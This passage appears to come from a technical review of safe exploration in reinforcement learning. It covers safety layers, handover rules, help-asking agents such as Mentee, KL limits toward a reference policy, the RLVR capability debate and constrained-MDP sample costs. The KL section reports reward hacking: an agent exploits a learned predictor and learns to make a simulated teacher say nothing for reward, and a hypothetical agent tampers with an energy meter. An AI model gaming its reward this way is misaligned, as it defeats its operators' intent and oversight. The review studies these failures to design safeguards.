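where g · a multiplies each part of the action by its estimated effect and adds up the results. A "safety layer" then looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal whose predicted reading is within the limit. If only one limit is at stake, the answer is

corrected action = a − λg, with λ = max(0, predicted reading − limit) / (g · g).

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees and the limit is 26. The agent proposes to set two controls to 1, which would raise the temperature by 2 degrees and 1 degree respectively. The predicted temperature is 27 degrees, so λ is 1/5, and the layer reduces the controls to 0.6 and 0.8, which lowers the prediction to exactly 26. The first control changes more because it has more effect on the temperature.

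Unlike methods based on likelihood ratios, this method can use logs from human operators without knowing how likely they were to choose each action. But the log has to contain varied actions, which the cooling-plant log often lacked. Dalal and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended at a time limit or at a violation. They report that the agent then learned without violating any constraint, but this excludes violations during the random phase. An operator whose system must stop after a violation could not collect data in this way.

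The correction also looks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is enough for many physical systems if the layer starts correcting slightly before the limit, which leaves a moving object room to slow down. Their formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which is reasonable for a robot avoiding the nearest obstacle but less so for a plant with 24 limits on its sensor readings. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a later variant that replaces the one-step prediction with a safety critic's estimate of total future cost. This variant moves the action in the direction that lowers the estimate. The critic learns from data collected during training, so early corrections may be poor.

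### When to hand over control

Dalal and colleagues note that industrial systems often pair an efficient controller with a conservative one, which takes over when a reading looks dangerous. If no conservative controller exists, a designer can train a recovery policy whose only goal is to keep the system safe. A second model estimates whether the recovery policy could still prevent a violation if it took over now. Both the policy and the model need data from dangerous or nearly dangerous states, since a recovery policy trained only on dry roads, for example, may fail to correct a skid.

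Any error in the second model can make the handover come too late. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the switching rule while the system runs, based on the errors their filter has made so far. The filter predicts a range of possible safety values for the main controller's next action, and hands over to a learned safe policy if the range suggests that the action might be unsafe.

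In a simple version of this idea, suppose the designer accepts errors in 5 per cent of predictions. To control the error rate, the filter widens its range by 0.19 after each error and narrows it by 0.01 after each correct prediction. The two changes balance when one prediction in 20 is wrong, however inaccurate the underlying model is.

Huriot and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of such errors stays below a level the user chooses, which they call a soft safety guarantee. In two simulated settings, their filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike its training data. The guarantee is weak for a system that must stop after a violation, because it applies only in the long run and the filter has to make errors to adjust. If the user sets the level at 5 per cent, a controller that acts every five minutes would make about 14 errors a day.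 Half-degree errors are harmless well inside the temperature limit, but any one of them could be serious near it.

The designer also has to consider how much the fallback would reduce the risk of a violation. Suppose that in one situation the risk is 10 per cent with the learner and 9 per cent with the fallback, while in another it is 5 per cent with the learner and zero with the fallback. If the operator wants few handovers, the second situation is the better place for one, although the first is more dangerous.

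#### A person as the guard

A person can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions, as Saunders and colleagues proposed. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than their own approach when the person can recognise the danger, because it interferes little with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments a person may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are unfamiliar, and so might not recognise the danger when the agent begins one.

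Constant supervision also takes a lot of a person's time. A designer could train a program to copy the person's decisions, but the program would need examples of blocked actions. If the agent proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 steps, collecting 300 examples takes about 3 million steps. That takes more than 28 years for a controller that acts every five minutes. A race car that receives 60 commands a second would need only about 14 hours, but nobody could react quickly enough to block an individual command.

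### Mentee: asking when there is more to learn

An agent that asks for help needs a person's attention only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues designed one called Mentee in response to their theorem about agents that try everything. Mentee leaves all its exploration to a mentor.

The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and each policy the mentor might follow, and it updates these as it observes results. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. At other times it defers, letting the mentor choose the action while it watches.

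Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. It measures learning by information gain, the KL divergence between its beliefs after watching the mentor and its beliefs beforehand. For example, suppose an action succeeds with some unknown probability, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first trial has an information gain of 0.19, but after 100 trials the expected gain from one more is about 0.005.

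If V is the expected gain from watching the mentor for m steps, Mentee calculates

min(1, ηV/m),

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. It does this for periods of every length and takes a weighted average, with weights of 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three and so on. The result is its probability of deferring. (The calculation also includes estimates from recent steps, so that a useful period of watching can run its full length.)

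Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor shrinks to zero. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would gain an infinite amount. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its own policy if that earned less.

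These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap can satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and destroy itself.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other squares held dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three agents designed to try everything, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps.

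A mentor who wanders at random is easy to outperform, and Mentee's candidate policies included the mentor's from the start. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. At the same rate of deferral, a controller that acts every five minutes would make about 19 requests a day.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows the right action for that input under the mentor's own policy. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened so far. The probability of surviving all T rounds is therefore the product

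μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues require the *total* regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, which is much stricter than the usual goal. In an ordinary learning problem, a total regret of √T is a good result. Over 10,000 rounds, that total would be 100, which could mean an extra risk of 1 per cent in every round, and the agent would have practically no chance of surviving.

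To use the mentor's advice more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar inputs, which relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the agent sees input x and takes the action the mentor would take for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the extra risk is at most 0.2 percentage points. The designer does not need to know L, unlike in SafeOpt's proof.

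#### Why this is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, an agent whose rate of asking for help shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible inputs, the numbers from 0 to 1, into equal sections, each with its own correct action. Knowing the correct action for one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges.

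Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times. It has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in half of them. Under local generalisation, a wrong action can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The risks from 450,000 wrong actions add up to about 11, so the agent survives with probability roughly e to the power −11, or less than 1 in 50,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

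The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

#### A mentor whose policy the agent can learn

Real mentors seldom follow a separate rule for each of 10,000 situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. One standard measure of whether a class can be learned is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "switch on the second chiller above x degrees" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule switches it on at 20 degrees but not at 25. The class in the impossibility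 proof has an infinite VC dimension.

If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated, both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, covers inputs chosen by an adversary. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, occasionally asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weight of policies whose action differs from the mentor's. In each round it picks a policy according to these weights and takes that policy's action only if the mentor has chosen the same action for a similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

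The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. The agent asks the mentor for help before it acts in an unfamiliar situation, which the early cloned policies in DAgger do not do.

### Adding reward and irreversible changes

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets, where the agent must also earn reward. They let the agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the agent enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the full difference in reward counts against the agent.

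The proof uses the fact that the algorithm never looks at the payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that stand for the probability of moving into a particular set of states. This means that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states at any time. If R is the bound on the total regret from avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum of payoffs, the reward regret is at most

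(T + 1) × R.

If R is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 100 in reward compared with the mentor. Since R shrinks to zero as T grows, the average loss per round does too.

The guarantee becomes weak when each state has many variables. For n variables, the bounds on the rate of asking and on the average regret shrink roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Halving the bounds requires a run 16 times as long with one variable, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as long with the 50 sensor readings of a cooling plant. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve this considerably, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking. They state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

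### What the mentor has to provide

Both theories assume that the mentor answers every request. A single mentor might manage 19 requests a day from one plant, but an operator with 100 plants would get 1,900 a day. The requests would tend to arrive together, since a heatwave creates unfamiliar conditions in every plant at once. Plaut and colleagues accept that a mentor may not always be available, and name cautious learning without one as future work.

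The mentor also has to answer before the situation changes. This is realistic for a chiller plant with five minutes between decisions, but the race car needs 120 commands in the two seconds a driver might take to respond. Even with a mentor, a system that cannot wait needs a fallback policy to keep it safe until the answer arrives.

Neither guarantee requires a perfect mentor, but the agent's safety depends on the mentor's. If the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent with almost no regret has about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. This condition is hard to meet because the agent asks for help in unusual situations, where the mentor may also have little experience.

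Finally, the agent needs a way to detect when it should ask for help. The 2025 algorithm measures the distance between states perfectly, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. If a detector misses 1 per cent of unfamiliar situations and the agent meets 1,000 of them, it will act without help in about ten.

### Doing better than the mentor

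Plaut and colleagues' algorithm learns only from the mentor's choices, not from rewards, so it cannot discover that another action would be better. Mentee does use rewards. In the grid, the mentor moved at random, but Mentee could learn from that walk where the dispensers were and then go back to them.

Plaut and colleagues describe a stronger result by Kosoy (2019), in which the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. The proof requires finitely many states and possible environments. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor chooses the best action 1 per cent of the time, the agent has to defer in that state about 100 times on average to see that action once. The agent can never adopt an action that the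 mentor always avoids, whereas a shielded agent can try any action that is safe according to the shield's model.

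## Does staying close to past behaviour keep an agent safe, and does it cap improvement?

Many designers who have no mentor or shield judge a new policy's risk by its distance from the reference policy. How much safety this provides depends on how they measure distance and whether they know the reference policy's probabilities or have only a learned estimate of them.

### What closeness guarantees

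Suppose the new policy takes no action more than β times as often as the reference policy does, so every likelihood ratio is at most β. (In conformal policy control, β was the clipping level before rescaling. Here it limits the final probabilities.) If no action has a negative loss, then

sum of (new probability × loss) ≤ β × sum of (reference probability × loss).

The expected loss therefore grows by at most a factor of β, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. In the earlier two-action example, the clipped policy took the risky action three times as often as the reference policy, and its violation rate was exactly three times as high.

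A quantilizer applies this bound by ranking the reference policy's actions by estimated reward and picking at random from the top fraction q, so no likelihood ratio exceeds 1/q. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising a reward that omits things the operators care about, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea. Cloning the best-scoring half of a log is a quantilizer with q = 1/2. In the earlier example, this raised the violation rate from 2.5 to 4.75 per cent, just under the doubling that the bound allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that someone still has to supply a trusted distribution and choose the acceptable risk, and that accepting more risk may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

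The bound fails if gains can offset losses. Suppose the reference policy gains 10 units nine times out of ten and loses 90 the tenth time, so its average loss is zero. If a new policy takes the losing action twice as often, the bound limits its average loss to twice the reference policy's, which is still zero, but its actual average loss is 10.

The limit must also apply to whole runs, because the ratios of successive actions multiply. A controller that makes 288 decisions a day, each with a ratio of up to 1.01, can make a day's sequence of actions almost 18 times as likely. To keep the daily ratio below 2, the designer would have to limit each decision's ratio to about 1.0024.

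A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because the divergence is an average. Suppose the reference policy takes a harmful action once in a million decisions and the new policy takes it once in a thousand. The harm becomes a thousand times as frequent, but the KL divergence is only

0.001 × ln 1,000 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006.

Running two chillers 50 per cent of the time instead of 20 had a divergence of 0.22, almost 40 times as large. A KL limit of 0.01 would forbid that change but allow the thousandfold increase in harm. Averaging the divergence over states, as is usual, can also hide a complete change of behaviour in a rare state.

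A KL limit still rules out every action that the reference policy never takes. This helps if the designer has the true reference policy, but in many systems the reference is a model trained to predict what people would do.

### When the reference policy is only a prediction

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), two of whom helped design Mentee, argue that a KL penalty becomes unreliable in that case. Suppose the operators of a plant never disable an alarm, but a model trained on their logs gives this action a probability of 0.5 per cent because the logs are not enough to rule it out. An agent that copies the model disables the alarm in 0.5 per cent of cases. The model is very close to the operators and the agent matches the model exactly, but the agent's KL divergence from the operators is infinite because it sometimes does something they never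 do.

A careful predictor has to assign some probability to such actions, especially in situations it has never seen. An agent trained to maximise reward can then seek out the actions the predictor did not exclude.

#### The theorem

The proof uses an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which gives a weight to every rule that a computer could follow. The starting weight halves with each extra bit in the rule's program, so simpler rules start with more. As data arrive, it shifts weight towards the rules that predicted them well.

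Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first day above 45 degrees at a cooling plant. For every rule that might describe the operators, the predictor also includes a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the log equally well, because E is not in it. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the variant's weight stays at least 2^−Δ times the original rule's weight.

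When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least that share of its probability, so an agent can adopt the policy with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the share is about one in a billion and the limit is about 21 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The total divergence stays within this limit however long the agent follows the policy. The argument holds no matter how safe the operators were.

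Δ consists of a small constant and the lengths of three descriptions: one of the reward function, one of the event E, and one of a number that combines the target reward with the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues concede that the third is harder to interpret.

More data hardly helps. A longer log affects the bound only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

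This is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. For example, if the cooling agent's reward came from an energy meter, it might get the highest reward by tampering with the meter.

Using another measure of distance may not help. The paper proves that if the limit is on total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference policy is the trusted policy itself. These may include actions the trusted policy never takes.

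#### A teacher who says nothing

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. A second model scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and these scores were the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

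A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never started to learn. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success.

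With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the reference policy that models it, as the theory predicts.

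GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent. Doubling the conversation length with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token, but silence did not become less common, and with 20 nats it became more common. A low divergence per token is therefore not reassuring in a long deployment.

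The researchers say the experiment does not directly validate the theorem, because both the predictor and the agent are too weak. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so one step of the argument remains untested. Solomonoff induction is also far from any real training method. The comparison with human teachers rests on a guess about Mixtral's training data, which nobody measured. The result is good evidence that an agent can exploit a predictor's leftover probability, but only weak evidence of how dangerous this would be.

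A limit on likelihood ratios seems less prone to this problem. If the model disables the alarm in 0.5 per cent of runs and the limit β is 2 over a whole run, the agent disables it in at most 1 per cent. But the designer then has to measure how safe the model itself is, since the operators' clean record no longer applies. Conformal policy control can do this if the model is already in service and produced the calibration data.

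#### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The researchers instead make the predictor pessimistic. It keeps a set of rules that are still plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of those rules. Suppose there are two actions and two plausible rules. One rule gives the actions probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the other gives them 60 and 40 per cent. The pessimistic probabilities are then 60 and 20 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent is the probability that the predictor asks for help.

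If the demonstrator's true rule is in the set, the predictor never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the predictor is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator. The predictor gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes, so the agent never takes it either. If the true rule was among the predictor's initial candidates, the designer can choose a setting that keeps it in the set forever with as high a probability as they want.

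Nobody knows how to compute such a predictor for a realistic system, so the proposal is untested. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may miss a plausible rule. The agent also needs a supervisor to ask. The probability of asking shrinks towards zero, since the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but the researchers accept that the continuing need for supervision may be a serious drawback.

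### Does closeness limit improvement?

The inequality that limits loss also limits reward. If no reward is negative, a policy whose likelihood ratios are at most β can earn at most β times what the reference policy earns. If β is 1.05, a violation rate of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.05 per cent, but a success rate of 10 per cent can rise only to 10.5 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how far agents can improve without such a limit, and most of the evidence comes from language models that solve mathematical problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The disagreement is over whether this training teaches the base model (the model before training) to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to find answers it could already produce.

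*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 test problems.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
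| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled success on a single attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had many attempts. The pattern was similar in coding and visual tasks. In a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could solve 23, including all 19 that a trained model could solve.

The middle column matters most for an agent that has to stop after a failure. A model that needs 256 attempts to find one good answer is useless if its first bad answer ends its deployment. Making known good behaviour more reliable is therefore an improvement, even if the agent never discovers anything new. It still requires a large departure from the reference policy, since no policy with a β below 2.8 could have gone from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent.

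#### The penalty or the search

Yue and colleagues ran this training without a KL penalty, so a penalty did not cause the narrowing. When they added a weak one (weight 0.001), success on one attempt stayed about the same, but success within 128 attempts fell a lot.

In theory, a weak KL penalty hardly limits how much the model can improve. *SAGE* (2026) applies the exponential formula for the best KL-penalised policy to answers that receive a reward of either 1 or 0. A penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ). If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it fewer than three times in a million with λ = 1, about 2 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.04.

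The greater difficulty is finding a correct answer. A typical method samples eight answers to each problem and reinforces the correct ones. With a success rate of one in a million, the model would need about 125,000 passes over the problem, on average, to produce one correct answer. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual KL penalty limits improvement by keeping the model to reasoning that the reference model already produces. That seems right for a strong penalty, but Yue and colleagues' runs without a penalty suggest that the difficulty of finding correct answers is often the tighter limit.

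Removing the penalty can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the performance of GRPO, a common algorithm, got worse during training when correct answers were rare and there was no KL term. That term measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data, rather than from a fixed reference. *ARMOR* (2026) found little room for a compromise with a fixed reference. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model improved briefly before training became unstable, and with a weight of 1, it stopped improving.

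A designer can instead update the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty during training worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy worked better still. But each replacement weakens the safety guarantee. If every stage has a β of 2, the expected loss after ten stages can be 1,024 times that of the original policy, unless the designer remeasures the loss along the way.

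#### Results that point beyond the base model

According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the main opposing view comes from ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. They argue that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model even when both get many attempts at each problem.

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested the two models that the ProRL group released on 115 problems that the models' common base had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The first model solved 9 of them within 1,024 attempts, and the second, which had trained for longer, solved 11. Another model, whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21 of the 99 problems that its own base had failed. Two models that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved 59 and 66 per cent of the problems their bases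 had failed. That comparison is loose, because the base models and training data differed, but it suggests that small models can learn to solve many such problems from a stronger model's solutions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply directly to Yue and colleagues. They also trained without a KL penalty, and tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell.

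The researchers trace the losses to practice on problems that the model already solves. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it within 256, so more practice cannot raise pass@256 but does concentrate probability on a few ways of answering. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model could learn from these problems because each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which moved probability towards answers it had not tried.

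The study's final method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on one competition, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the share changed by between 0 and 0.4 percentage points. The study shows that training need not narrow what a model can do, but it provides only weak evidence that training can greatly expand it. It covers only models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set.

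Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger gain. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the new solutions began with a teacher, the gain is not evidence that a model can find them alone. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also concludes that going beyond the base model requires something extra, such as a teacher, a search procedure or tools.

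Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it succeeds about six times in a million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 80 per cent, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time without having learned a new step. An agent could improve in the same way by combining familiar actions, although a record of each action on its own would not show that the combination is safe.

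### Two experiments

To test safety, researchers could use a demonstrator whose action probabilities they know exactly, such as a program that never takes one marked action. They would train predictors on logs of different lengths, then train agents that are rewarded for the marked action and test them in situations the logs do not cover. If Cohen and colleagues are right, stronger agents will take the marked action more often at the same KL budget, and longer logs will barely reduce this. The action should disappear when the budget is measured against the demonstrator itself rather than a predictor. If the action instead becomes rare as the logs grow, an ordinary KL penalty may be enough for designers with plenty of data.

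To test whether staying close to past behaviour caps improvement, researchers could train models without a teacher, using several KL penalty weights including zero, and test them on new problems that the base model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The base model would also need a fresh set of attempts, because it may have failed some of these problems by chance. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, that problem has a 36 per cent chance of being in the test set, and the base model then has a 64 per cent chance of solving it on the second run. If the trained models stay ahead as both get 10,000 and then 100,000 attempts, training has taken them well beyond what the base model can practically reach. If the base model catches up, training has mostly made its rare successes more frequent. A lead only at low KL weights would mean that the penalty was limiting improvement,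 while no lead at any weight would point to the search as the limit.

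## What safety costs

A safety constraint can reduce an agent's reward, because it may rule out the policies that earn the most. It can also slow learning, because the agent has to find out which policies meet the constraint. Theory mostly describes the slower learning, while simulations and real systems give some idea of both effects.

### How many more trials a strict limit takes

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that learns from a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. The agent has to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best permitted policy's. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of trials it needs is

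SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the final policy may exceed the cost budget by up to ε, and

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) if it may not exceed the budget at all.

An agent that may slightly exceed its limit needs as many trials as an agent with no constraint, so a lenient limit adds almost nothing to the learning time. A strict limit multiplies the number of trials by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where γ is the discount factor and ζ is the slack, the margin by which the most cautious policy stays under the budget.

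If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a run is at most 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a share of the largest possible cost. A slack of 0.1 on this scale multiplies the trials by 100, and a slack of 0.01 multiplies them by 10,000. If 0.1 and 0.01 are instead in units of cost and γ = 0.99, the largest possible cost is 100, and the factors become a million and 100 million.

The slack matters because the agent can only estimate a policy's violation rate, so it has to aim below the limit to be sure of meeting it. Suppose the limit is 2 violations a day, and an ambitious setting causes exactly 2 and saves 5 more units of energy than the most cautious setting. If the agent's estimate can be off by 0.05, it has to aim for 1.95. When the cautious setting causes no violations, the agent needs to use it for only 2.5 per cent of the day, which reduces savings by 0.125 units. When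 the cautious setting causes 1.9 violations a day, the agent has to use it for half the day and loses 2.5 units. To reduce this loss to 0.125 units, the agent must measure the violation rate 20 times as precisely, which takes 400 times as many trials.

In general, the agent aims Δ below the budget by following the most cautious policy in a share Δ/ζ of its runs. A run earns at most 1/(1 − γ), so this lowers its reward by up to Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep the loss below ε, the agent has to estimate costs to within about (1 − γ)ζε, instead of ε. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so the agent needs 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many trials.

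Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With enough trials, the strict agent still comes within ε of the best permitted policy, so strictness makes learning slower but doesn't lower the final reward.

However, their strict limit applies only to the final policy's expected cost, so it still allows some violations. Ruling them out requires a budget of zero. Because costs cannot be negative, no policy then has any slack, and the formula for the strict limit becomes infinite. A designer who wants certainty therefore needs advance knowledge, such as SafeOpt's smoothness constant or a shield's model of the water tank.

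Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, found the same gap for an agent that learns by acting, without a simulator. For episodes of H steps, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes with the lenient limit and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) with the strict one. If the slack is a tenth of the largest possible cost, the strict limit again requires 100 times as many episodes. As in some of the earlier theorems, cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones in the count of violations during learning. For tasks that continue indefinitely, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a bound for the strict limit that also grows with 1/ζ².

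An operator might set the cost budget at the violation rate of the existing rules, since people already accept that rate. Following those rules then uses the whole budget and leaves no room to explore, so learning will be slow unless the designer can find a more cautious policy. Raising the budget slightly could make learning much faster, much as a larger permitted loss α reduces the extra regret in conservative bandits.

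### Safety Gym

These bounds cover the worst case in problems small enough for the agent to list every state. In larger problems, researchers use simulated robots to measure how much constraints reduce performance. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of such simulations. A simple rolling robot, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Packt Hub counted 18 environments at the release, plus nine for checking performance separately from safety. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that incurred a cost of 1 on each unsafe step could be unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time.

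Ray and colleagues found that simple Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on violations, kept violations near the limit more reliably than constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO exceeded the limit in nearly all the environments, which they attributed to approximation errors. Achiam, a co-author, had also led the work on CPO, so the researchers were not favouring their own method.

### How the comparison stands in 2026

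*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the main successor to Safety Gym. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) adapted some of its tasks to run on graphics processors, added new ones and made most of them harder. They trained seven methods that account for costs, along with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores them. Each method had 500 million steps per task and ten random seeds, and the cost limit was again 25 per episode.

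The methods included an ordinary Lagrangian method and Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state. P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over the limit. FOCOPS restricts the size of each policy update, as CPO does. CRPO tries to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce cost when it is not.

The table gives the final reward at the easiest level, with cost in brackets. It leaves out two tasks in which PPO already met the limit.

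| Task | PPO (no constraint) | Lagrangian | Best method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | Lagrangian, 34.3 (24.9) |
| Walk on six legs with two feet raised | 16.8 (59.5) | 15.5 (9.6) | P3O, 16.6 (12.1) |
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | FOCOPS, 64.3 (24.4) |
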